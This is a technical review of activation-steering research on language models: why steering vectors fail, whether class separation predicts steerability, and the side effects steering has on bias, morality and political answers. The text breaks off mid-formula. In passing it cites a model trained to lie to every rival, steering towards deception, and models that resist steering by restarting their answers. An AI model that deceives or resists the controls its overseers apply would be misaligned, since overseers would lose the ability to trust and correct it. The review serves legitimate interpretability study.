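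When adding a vector does not change the behaviour, copying a whole activation from one kind of prompt into another helps show whether the problem is the vector or the location. If copying changes the behaviour, the activation at that location affects it and the vector is inadequate. If copying has no effect either, the model probably does not use that layer and token for this behaviour.

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, found the first pattern in a model with 25.7 million parameters that tended to mistake correlations for causes. Replacing activations in two middle layers produced 89% of the desired change in behaviour, but adding a vector at the located site reduced the bias only from 0.382 to 0.264, against a target of 0.08. Xun concludes that linear steering has a limit there. However, Xun tested only two vector strengths, and the bias was still falling at the larger one.

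A good direction can also appear ineffective when it is applied at the wrong layer. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered a multimodal model (text, sound and images) towards joyful writing. At layer 27, where their probe worked best, steering raised a separate classifier's joy rating by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering raised the rating by 0.15 at layer 18 and by 0.55 when applied to four layers together.

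The researchers report a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares four layers with one. For single layers, the gap is about sevenfold, and the margin of error at layer 18 just includes zero. Layer 27 is also the model's last layer, so no later layer could process the change.

Choosing a layer by how well it separates the classes often works better than this. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), steering at the layer with the highest d′, a measure of class separation, achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. But the best layer for a probe can be almost arbitrary. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probe scores varied little after the first three eighths of the models' layers.

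Editing an activation and checking the model's next steps gives more direct evidence that the model uses the information there. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to update a written state after each move in a series. They then altered the activation for one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which could not have happened if the vector only favoured one answer.

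### Checking whether later layers cancel the change

Bigelow and colleagues' evidence may not show correction. The later probes could miss the added vector because other layers cancelled it, or because the probes measure happiness along a different direction. For example, if steering adds (1, 0) and the later probes measure only the second entry, they would show no change even if nothing had removed the vector.

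An experimenter can tell these apart by running the model with and without steering and comparing what each later layer adds to the residual stream. If a layer cancels the vector, the difference between its two outputs would point in the opposite direction, such as (−1, 0).

Steering with the difference in means worked at one layer, which fits the second explanation slightly better. If the model's layers corrected any unwarranted rise in happiness, they should have corrected the rise from this vector too. Steering seven layers would help under either explanation, because it could overcome a correction or supply the direction that matters at each layer. It also adds more to the activations in total, so a fair control would add the same total at one layer.

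Models can also compensate for steering in the text they generate. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) documents steered models that break off an answer and explicitly start again. Removing features associated with this self-correction made it 25% less common. Kocielnik and colleagues' measure would miss it, because detecting it requires reading whole answers and their measure uses only the probabilities of the immediate answer.

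### Checking the dose

Testing a vector at several strengths, and recording the share of usable answers at each, shows whether it is too weak or breaks the output. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiment, compliance rose up to α = 7, and repetition became severe at α = 10. The linear discriminant caused refusals and repetition but hardly raised compliance, so it probably didn't fail because it was too weak. Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors from descriptions and profiles probably weren't too weak either. Across a sixteenfold range of strengths, they changed the questionnaire answers but never affected the games more than random vectors might.

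A steering vector as long as the natural differences between activations can be far too short to have an effect. In a second experiment, Shih and colleagues steered one model to translate English into Spanish and another to put verbs into the past tense. The vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations with and without a correct demonstration of the task. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect. A vector that fails at this length may therefore still work at a greater one. However, success at 77 times the length is weak evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

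Weak steering therefore remains a possible explanation for Walsh and Barkett's result. On the prompts they steered, the average natural gap between paper and realised outcomes was 137, and their largest steering strength was 150. If both figures use the same scale, their steering never went much beyond the natural gap. They also applied it at only one token.

For steering to show an effect, the behaviour must also have room to change, and the measure must be able to detect the change. Jayabahu's trained model already lied to every rival, so steering it towards more lying could not have had a visible effect. Gemma gave its bets as whole numbers, which often stayed the same after steering. The probabilities it assigned to different bets could reveal smaller shifts.

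## Whether better separation predicts better steering

The failures described so far differ in model, layer and measure, so they can't show whether well-separated behaviours are generally easier to steer. Testing this requires studies that steer many behaviours in the same way and compare the results. Two such studies found a clear relation between separation and steering, and a third found none.

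### Measuring steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced the measure that both positive studies use. They steered two chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which test an attitude or a personality trait. One dataset tests for short-sightedness, with questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each question, the researchers measured

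m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. They added the difference in means at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and averaged m over the test questions at each multiplier. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these averages plotted against the multipliers. If the average m is −2, 0.5 and 3 at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1, steerability is 2.5.

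The average effect of steering can hide opposite effects on individual questions. In several datasets, steering lowered m on almost half the questions instead of raising it. This count includes any drop, however small, so a vector with no consistent effect would also lower m on about half the questions. But in some datasets the effects fell into two groups, one of them negative, which looks more like a real reversal than random variation around zero.

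The answer format explained part of this. The researchers had randomised whether A or B showed the behaviour, yet some vectors worked better when A showed it and others when B did. Suppose a vector's effect on the behaviour raises m by 1, but the vector also favours A over B by 2. Then m rises by 3 when A shows the behaviour and falls by 1 when B does. The average effect is +1, even though m falls on half the questions.

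Datasets that were more steerable in Llama-2-7B also tended to be more steerable in Qwen-1.5-14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When Tan and colleagues repeated their search for the best layer on the least steerable datasets, they found the same layer for almost all of them. A badly chosen layer therefore doesn't explain the failures. The remaining explanations are the datasets or the way models represent the behaviours.

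### Two predictors from the training activations

Braun (2025) looked for the explanation in the activations used to build each vector. This master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, appeared online in 2026. It extends the shorter paper by Braun and colleagues and uses the same kind of matched pairs. It covers 36 of the datasets in one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per dataset.

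The first predictor is how well the pairs agree on a direction. If δᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i and v is the steering vector, then

agreement = average of cos(δᵢ, v)

The second is d′ along the line through the two class means. Braun takes the typical spread to be the root mean square of the two classes' standard deviations along that line.

Both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with steerability, the average effect of steering, and the share of questions on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. For the six most steerable datasets, steering raised m by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, depending on how Braun worded the training prompts, and had the opposite effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions. For the six least steerable datasets, it had the opposite effect on about half of the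 questions, and its average effect was negative with some wordings.

Part of the correlation with steerability may come from how long the vectors are. Because v is the average of the differences,

length of v = average of (length of δᵢ × cos(δᵢ, v))

If the differences are about equally long, the length of v is their typical length times the agreement. The differences were about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets, which implies an agreement near 0.5, and more than four times as long in the least steerable, which implies an agreement below 0.25. Braun added v without rescaling it, so a multiplier of 1 moved activations at least twice as far in the most steerable datasets as in the least steerable. Steerability would then differ between the two groups even if the model were equally sensitive to every vector.

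Differences in vector length matter less for the wrong-way questions, because when the push is small, doubling the length changes the size of an effect but not its sign. The finding that better separation goes with fewer wrong-way questions is therefore the more convincing of the two. Rescaling all 36 vectors to the same length would show how much of the other finding is due to length.

### Classes that overlap along the steering line

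Braun uses a two-dimensional picture to show how a behaviour can be linearly separable and still score poorly on d′. The two classes overlap considerably when projected onto the line between their means, but a linear classifier with a tilted boundary separates them fairly well. The earlier two-entry example has this pattern, with a d′ of 1.0 along the mean difference and 3.2 along the discriminant. Adding v moves one class average onto the other, but the step is small compared with each class's spread in that direction.

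In the real data, the linear discriminant and logistic regression separated the classes with little overlap, even for poorly steerable datasets. However, Braun fitted these classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and then measured separation on the same activations. By Cover's formula, a flat boundary could have split those activations under almost any labels. Showing that the poorly steerable behaviours are linearly separable would require held-out activations.

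The less steerable datasets had lower d′ along both classifiers' directions, even on the training activations. Across all 36 datasets, d′ along the mean difference correlated with d′ along the logistic regression direction but not with d′ along the discriminant. The choice of direction therefore affects which behaviours look well separated.

There is some direct evidence on which line matters for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares a whole family of directions,

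w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix within a class and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the correction for correlated noise is strong, as in the linear discriminant. As λ grows, w turns towards the mean difference. The researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, comparing directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. In all six combinations, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that classified best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

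So d′ along the mean difference is a sensible candidate for predicting steering, and a more obvious one than the accuracy of the best possible probe.

### A signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the relation more widely. They used six instruction-tuned models and 38 datasets, of which 26 cover personas, 7 safety and 5 truthfulness. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

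SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

The numerator is the squared distance between the class means. Each trace, written Tr, adds up the variances of all the activation entries within one class. The table gives the correlation of this ratio, and of the agreement between pairs, with steerability:

| Model | Signal-to-noise ratio | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
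| Gemma-3-12B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Each data point is one dataset at one layer, so these figures reflect both which behaviours respond and which layers work. Bhattarai and Alhanai separated the two by removing the average for each layer or for each dataset. Removing layer averages mostly leaves differences between datasets, and the correlation over all models was then 0.74, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Removing dataset averages leaves differences between layers, and the figures were then 0.74 and 0.56. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the data points are not fully independent.

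Separation does not always help in choosing which layer to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of speech-recognition models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64 for speakers' age in HuBERT, but 0.004 for speakers' sex or gender in Whisper.

Vector length could also affect the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability, since ‖v‖² appears in the ratio and steerability measures the effect per multiple of v. Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated the ratio's numerator and denominator with steerability separately on the persona datasets. The full ratio predicted steerability better than either part alone in every model except Qwen3-4B. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the correlation, but it may still contribute.

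A low ratio does not mean that a probe will fail. In the constructed example with 4,096 entries, the class means are 6 units apart and every entry has a variance of 1 within each class, so

SNR = 6² / (4,096 + 4,096) ≈ 0.004

even though a probe is right 99.9% of the time. The ratio adds up the noise in every direction, while d′ uses only the noise along one line. With 100 entries instead of 4,096, d′ would still be 6, but the ratio would be 0.18.

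### Why the ratio tracks the true direction

To find out what the ratio detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction, v₀:

x = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

The coefficient α has a higher mean in one class than in the other. The other directions are background features, and only 20 to 120 of them are active in each activation. In each of 6,000 runs, the researchers computed a difference in means from 400 pairs. They varied the gap between the classes, the number of entries and the number of active features across runs. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated vector and v₀. Its rank correlation was only −0.33 with the number of active features and about zero with how much the feature directions overlapped.

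The researchers suggest that the ratio predicts steerability because it shows how well the estimated vector recovers the true direction. The 0.91 follows almost directly from how averages behave. Let D be the true distance between the class means, T the sum of the two traces and n the number of examples in each class. If the examples are independent, the noise in v adds about T/n to its squared length, so

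cos² ≈ D² / (D² + T/n) = 1 − 1 / (n × SNR)

where the SNR uses the estimated v. With n fixed, a higher ratio must usually come with a better estimate. In the constructed example with 250 examples per class, the estimated ratio is 0.0084 and the formula gives a cosine of 0.72, the same value as before.

The simulation therefore shows that the ratio detects random error in the estimate. The simulation can't show whether a model responds to a well-estimated vector, because the artificial activations produce no output. It also leaves out systematic errors, since the background features are equally common in both classes. If one class contained more formal writing, the ratio could be high because the vector reliably captured formality.

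Real steering data also come in pairs, which the ratio ignores. In the constructed example, matched pairs make v more accurate, but the estimated ratio falls from 0.0084 to 0.0048 because v contains less noise. Agreement rises as it should, from about 0.09 to 0.21. Agreement should therefore predict steering better than the ratio does for paired data, but in the six models it did about as well or slightly worse.

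### Fifty behaviours with no relation

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025; first titled *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*) reached the opposite conclusion. It covers 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, personas such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and features of style such as punctuation. For each behaviour, the researchers combined five encouraging and five discouraging prompts with 20 questions and computed a difference in means at layer 15. The steered model then wrote free-form answers, and GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each one showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

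The correlation between the separation of the training examples and the average rating was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the result is compatible with a weak correlation but not with one as strong as Bhattarai and Alhanai reported.

Bas and Novak are unclear about what they mean by separation. They describe it in one place as the difference between the activations of positive and negative examples, and in another as the difference in how strongly those examples express the trait. The second would be a property of the text, not of the geometry of the activations.

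If they did use activations, they used the raw difference, without dividing by the variation within each class. The length of that difference is a poor guide to the vector's quality when the number of examples varies. In the constructed example, a vector from 10 examples per class would be about 29 units long and have a cosine of 0.21 with the true direction, while one from 250 per class would be 8.3 units long and have a cosine of 0.72. When Bas and Novak added examples, the raw differences also shrank and steering improved.

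They also measure the level of the behaviour after steering, whereas steerability measures how much it changes. Steered answers scored 90.8 for personality traits and 51.4 for public figures. But prompting the same model to adopt the trait or identity gave scores of 87.9 and 89.1. An assistant is probably agreeable and conscientious without steering, so a high rating for those traits does not show that the vector had much effect. Subtracting each behaviour's unsteered rating would give a fairer comparison.

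### Comparing the designs

| Study | Behaviours | Measure of separation | Measure of steering | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | 36 | Agreement, and d′ along the mean difference | Change in answer logits | Positive and significant |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | 38 | Signal-to-noise ratio | Change in answer logits | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Bas and Novak | 50 | Unnormalised difference | GPT-4.1's rating of free text | −0.045 |

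No study has tested why these results differ, so any explanation is an inference. The obvious one, that dividing separation by the variation within classes makes it predictive, is probably not enough. Braun's more steerable datasets also had longer steering vectors, so raw length would probably have predicted steerability on those datasets too.

The difference in outcome measures seems at least as important. For the multiple-choice datasets, the vector comes from activations at the answer letter and the test measures the logits of those same letters, so the training activations closely match the test. In free text, a vector has to change many tokens without damaging the answer. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that ratings usually peaked at low or moderate strengths and then fell. If their averages include the higher strengths, those averages partly measure the strength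 at which each vector starts to damage the text.

The variety of behaviours that Bas and Novak tested could also hide a relation between separation and steering. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens to measure how often each layer's activations already pointed to the correct next word. For 24 concepts with matched prompts and two possible answers each, the highest score across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. For concepts that differed in prompt format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18. Bas and Novak's behaviours range from double spacing to impersonating Einstein, so they differ far more than Billa's mismatched concepts.

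Researchers could test these explanations by computing d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio for the 50 behaviours, and by having a judge rate free text steered with Braun's 36 vectors.

### Separated but not connected to the output

Billa's results also suggest why separation alone might not be enough for steering. When Gemma-2-2B had to continue a sequence such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", a small neural network could recover 91% of the answers from layer 5, while the logit lens recovered none until layer 18. Steering at layer 13 had almost no effect, but steering at layer 24 worked. Billa concludes that steering with a difference in means works once the concept lines up with the directions the model uses to choose its next word.

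However, this predictor and its outcome overlap because the logit lens applies the model's output weights to an activation, and steering success is a change in the probability that those same weights produce. The correlation is useful for choosing a layer when the behaviour is producing a single word. It may not hold for behaviours such as deference, which can appear in many words and which later layers may still have to turn into an answer.

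A low logit-lens score shows only that one set of linear weights, the model's output weights, can't decode the concept at that layer. A trained linear probe might still succeed there, so a low score also doesn't show that the concept is non-linear, although Billa's framework assumes it does.

### Which individual examples respond

Separation is measured over a whole dataset, so even if it predicts the average effect of steering well, it doesn't identify which questions steering will push the wrong way. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the activations can't fully predict this either. In their account, making a particular text express a concept requires a change that combines several overlapping concepts. A vector averaged over many texts differs from the ideal change for each one, and the sideways part of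 that difference can either help or hinder steering.

Gao and colleagues show that an experimenter can estimate the size of the sideways part but can't predict which of these effects it will have, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector. For instance, the vector (1, 1) could be one unit each of two concepts along the axes, or a single concept along the diagonal. Their experiments on 100 concepts fit this geometry. But the proof assumes that the experimenter knows only the difference vector, so other information may still help.

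The model's own confidence is one such piece of information. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when their wrong answers changed between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they kept repeating the same wrong answer. Logits could show whether Braun's datasets follow a similar pattern, with the model starting out most certain on the wrong-way questions.

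### Correlation and cause

All the positive results on separation are correlations. Braun suggests that separation and steerability may both result from a third factor, the model's coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai leave open whether the model uses the separation they measure.

Braun's comparison of seven ways of writing the training prompts comes closest to an experiment on this question. Versions that began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or with five worked examples, made the pairs agree much more closely. With instructions and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough in most datasets to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from the full set.

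No version consistently outperformed the others, although these vectors should have worked better if closer agreement caused better steering. Datasets that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with all of them, even though vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Braun concludes that steerability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts can't fix poor steerability.

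Another explanation for the null result is that the instructions raised agreement in a way that is irrelevant to steering. The same instruction appears in every pair, so it adds the same component to every difference, whether or not that component affects the answer. Noël's test-awareness directions were stable for a similar reason and still changed with the wording. The comparison also favoured the plain prompts because every test question used their format. This could have hidden a real benefit of the other prompts.

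## What else changes when one vector is added

Steerability measures only the behaviour that a vector is meant to change. A vector can score well and still alter the model's moral judgements or political answers, and nobody will notice these changes without testing for them. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered one kind of agreement with little effect on the other kind or on praise, but they tested for few other side effects. *SteeringSafety* covers a much wider range.

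The researchers behind this benchmark tested five steering methods on three main models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They targeted one area of behaviour at a time and used 18 datasets to measure changes in that area and in all the others. Besides bias, hallucination, reasoning and refusal of harmful requests, the datasets cover:

- social behaviours, such as sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to keep the user talking;
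- honesty and factuality, including whether the model quietly changes a user's opinion when rewording it;
- normative judgement, meaning answers to moral dilemmas and agreement with political statements.

Of the three methods that add a vector, one adds the difference in means and two add a principal component. The remaining methods either remove the activation's component along the difference in means or reset it to a typical value.

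### Effectiveness and entanglement

Let y be the model's score on a dataset before steering and y′ its score afterwards, both from 0 to 1. The benchmark defines

effectiveness = average over the target datasets of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √(average over all other datasets of (y′ − y)²)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes elsewhere, in either direction. Here is an invented example with two target datasets and four others:

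| Dataset | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Target 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| Other 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Other 2 | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| Other 3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Other 4 | 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.03 |

effectiveness = (0.10 / 0.40 + 0.02 / 0.10) / 2 = 0.225

entanglement = √((0² + 0.02² + 0.06² + 0.03²) / 4) = 0.035

The researchers also report effectiveness divided by entanglement, which is 6.4. This ratio makes the vector look more precise than it is, because only effectiveness is adjusted for the starting score. Without that adjustment, the target scores rose by 0.06 on average, just 1.7 times the entanglement. The researchers chose not to rescale entanglement because a rise from 99% to 100% would then count as much as a rise from 0% to 100%. But this makes the ratio favour targets with high starting scores, such as bias.

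### Steering against hallucination and bias

Steering against bias had small effects. Even successful attempts were less than 20% effective, both on BBQ and on a test of whether models agree with toxic statements about demographic groups.

Some of these gains may be due to chance. For each vector, the researchers tried dozens of combinations of layer and strength and kept the one with the best score on 180 validation questions. Choosing settings this way can produce a small gain even if the vector has nothing to do with bias. On the toxic statements, the best strength for the difference-in-means vector was +2 in Qwen but −2 in Gemma and −3 in Llama. The sign should be the same if the vector represents bias in the same way in all three models.

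The effect of steering on hallucination depended on the type of hallucination. In Gemma and Qwen, steering barely reduced extrinsic hallucinations, which are claims that neither the prompt nor the training data support. In Llama, two methods raised accuracy by about half, but the steered model still answered only about 11% of the validation questions correctly, so the gain was probably around four percentage points.

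Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt or go beyond it, and some models responded better to steering against them. The tests require a model to answer from a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, point out when a passage contradicts itself, and decline to answer when a passage lacks the answer. A vector built from all three could affect how readily a model accepts what it reads, as well as how often it invents things.

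The next table shows the entanglement in percentage points and how much of it came from changes for the worse (measured with squared changes). It leaves out political answers because neither direction of change counts as worse.

| Area affected | Hallucination steering | Harmful share | Bias steering | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 90% | 3.4 | 93% |
| Social behaviours | 4.2 | 62% | 3.7 | 67% |
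| Honesty and factuality | 3.1 | 61% | 3.1 | 76% |
| Bias | 2.9 | 83% | – | – |
| Hallucination | – | – | 2.2 | 52% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% | 0.8 | 85% |
| Refusal | 0.8 | 70% | 0.7 | 87% |

Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, and reasoning hardly changed. The evidence is stronger for normative judgement than for social behaviours. The moral test has 750 questions, so a change of 6.9 points is about 52 answers. Each social behaviour has only about 110 prompts, so a change of 4 points is four or five answers, and GPT-4o judges each free-text answer. The researchers treat the social results as trends rather than precise measurements.

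The reasoning result covers only questions that the models answered immediately with a single letter, so steering could still disrupt longer reasoning. On a test of reasoning about long documents, no score moved by more than 6.1 points. But without steering, Llama scored only 26.1% on that test, about what it would get by guessing among four options, so it had little ability to lose.

Across all runs, including those that targeted refusal, the researchers counted 515 harmful changes, 343 beneficial ones and 132 cases of no change. The harmful changes account for 84.3% of the entanglement, which implies that they were typically almost twice as large as the beneficial ones. Any disturbance might produce some of this imbalance, because a model that gets 90% of questions right has nine times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. Testing a random vector of the same length would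 show how much of the imbalance arises this way, but the five methods don't include one.

Side effects also differed between vectors with the same target. In Llama, one vector against extrinsic hallucination also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while another increased it. Some side effects were counterintuitive. Steering Llama towards more moral answers improved its moral score by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods also made it more biased on both tests.

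### Political answers moved in opposite directions

To measure political leaning, the researchers used Fulay and colleagues' matched statements and counted how often each model preferred the left-leaning one. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. The largest shifts under hallucination steering were 28% to the left and 25% to the right.

These figures are based on the probabilities of the two answer letters, so they don't always describe what the models wrote. The researchers used probabilities because 35% of Gemma's answers and 67% of Llama's in the standard runs named neither option.

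With that method, a preference for one answer letter can look like a political shift. Suppose a model picks the left-leaning statement 80% of the time, and that statement is option A in half the questions. A vector that only made the model favour A would pull the 80% towards 50%, which would look like a shift of up to 30 points to the right. Tan and colleagues found vectors that cause this kind of letter preference, so it might explain part of Llama's shift, but it can't explain Gemma's if Gemma already leaned left, as most models do.

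### Limiting drift and steering conditionally

By default, the researchers discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-word predictions too much on everyday instructions. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different, and set the limit at an average of 0.1. For example, changing a 50–50 choice between two words to about 71–29 gives a divergence of 0.1.

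Without the limit, steering worked better against hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. For one principal-component vector in Llama, for example, the best strength within the limit was 1, with a validation score of 0.49, while the best strength without it was 3, with a score of 0.66. So the strengths that worked best against hallucination sometimes also changed the model's ordinary output.

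According to the published settings, removing the limit changed the chosen layer or strength in only 2 of 30 cases for bias, compared with 12 of 30 for hallucination.

The researchers also tried conditional steering without the limit. They compared each prompt's activation with a stored vector and steered only if the cosine similarity fell on the chosen side of a threshold. For hallucination, this was usually the most effective setup and added only a little entanglement. One method cut Gemma's hallucinations on self-contradictory passages by 54.5%. But conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination still made Llama more biased and its answers less moral.

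Conditional steering did poorly for bias. The researchers chose the threshold by comparing the target prompts with Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They explain the poor result by saying that the bias questions resemble these instructions so closely that the condition triggers steering when it should not.

Their calibration figures fit this explanation badly for BBQ. They report an F1 score for each condition, where 1 means no errors. The scores average about 0.90 for BBQ, 0.89 for intrinsic hallucination and 0.83 for extrinsic hallucination. If these scores measure how well a condition separates target prompts from Alpaca's instructions, the separation was at least as good for BBQ as for hallucination.

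The condition may also have partly detected multiple-choice questions. BBQ consists of them and Alpaca mostly does not, so a condition based on format would separate the two well. But it would also switch steering on for the multiple-choice tests of reasoning, morality and politics. Li and colleagues' classifier, which made bias steering more accurate, was trained on exam questions labelled as cases not to steer. Using such questions to set the threshold might help here too.

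### Superposition as a possible explanation

*SteeringSafety* suggests that side effects may come from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. The paper does not test this hypothesis, and its measurements do not depend on it.

For example, a model could fit three features into two dimensions by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart:

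(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises its score along that direction by 1 and lowers its score along each of the other two directions by 0.5. No vector can change one of the three scores alone, because the three always add up to zero.

In a real model, two features could overlap far less. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016, so adding one unit of one feature would change the score of another by about 0.016. If features were arranged at random, steering would change everything slightly and would be less likely to change moral judgement so much more than reasoning.

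The uneven pattern therefore needs another explanation. The features for hallucination and morality may overlap more than random directions do, or the vectors may contain something else that differed between the training examples. The second explanation could hold without superposition.

In *SteeringSafety*'s version of the hypothesis, different behaviours share neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But the same neuron can serve unrelated purposes in different contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The low rate was also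 measured on ordinary text, whereas a steering vector can change the inputs of many neurons at once, so the rate doesn't rule out interference between behaviours that share neurons.

### Independent probes, overlapping effects

Side effects can occur even when a model's activations represent two concepts separately. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using grammar rules to generate about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence had a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers could control how often two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

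Linear probes trained on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, one for each label, were accurate on their own label and at chance on the other concepts. By this test, each model's activations represented the four concepts independently.

The researchers steered with features from sparse autoencoders. Most features predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. The researchers expected that steering one feature might not change its concept much but would leave the other concepts unchanged.

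They took the feature that correlated best with each label and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. This amounts to adding a multiple of that feature's vector. A probe on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every label changed. Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is a probability. The researchers summarised the results as

selectivity = change in the target label / sum of the changes in labels of other concepts

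with all changes counted as positive. Vennemeyer and colleagues divide by the largest other change instead, so scores on the two measures are not comparable.

Steering usually moved the target label as intended, but it also moved many others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data. Each case has seven to nine labels from other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.29 means those labels each moved 40% to 50% as much as the target on average. Joshi and colleagues' autoencoders, which learn from differences between activations, had lower average selectivity than the best standard type.

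However, the effects of different features hardly interacted. Steering two features at once changed a label by almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one separately. These sums explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the combined effect.

An activation with two entries shows how all of this can be true together. Suppose x₁ represents sentiment and x₂ represents domain, and the two vary independently. A probe can read each concept from its own entry. But suppose that later layers compute

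evidence for positive sentiment = x₁ + 0.4x₂

evidence for science = x₂ + 0.4x₁

Adding (1, 0) raises the evidence for positive sentiment by 1 and the evidence for science by 0.4. Adding (0, 1) raises them by 0.4 and 1. Adding both vectors raises each by 1.4, the sum of the separate effects. The concepts are independent where the probe reads them, and the two vectors don't interact, but each vector still changes the evidence for both concepts.

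Being able to read two concepts independently is therefore not enough to show that they can be steered independently. A probe measures what the activations contain at the steered layer, but a vector's effect also depends on how later layers process it. This later processing is a third possible source of the side effects in *SteeringSafety*, besides superposition and impure vectors.

Some of the overlap may reflect patterns of language that the model has learned. Scientific prose tends to use the passive more than fantasy does, so a model steered towards science could reasonably assign more probability to passive verbs. A vector would then have to counteract this association to change the domain alone.

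Mueller and colleagues steered with autoencoder features rather than with the probes' own directions or differences in means, and those alternatives might have been more selective. They also measured the effects with probes on the final layer, so the changes in the text itself could be smaller.

### One vector for four tasks

The effects in Mueller and colleagues' experiment added up predictably, but Hewitt (2026) shows in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that effects don't always do so. Hewitt tested the common assumptions that a longer vector means more of the same feature and that adding two vectors combines their features.

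Hewitt found the vectors by optimisation rather than by averaging activations. The procedure adjusted each vector to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty for large departures from the model's usual predictions.

In the first experiment, Hewitt learned a single vector v and four strengths. Adding v at each strength steers the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, v₁ steers towards one task and v₂ towards another, but v₁ + v₂ steers towards an unrelated third task.

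Neither result would be possible if the later layers were linear, because doubling a vector would then double its effect, and the effect of a sum would be the sum of the effects. But the MLPs in each layer are non-linear. For instance, let relu(x) equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. If α is the strength of steering, three such units can compute

relu(α − 1) − 2 × relu(α − 2) + relu(α − 3)

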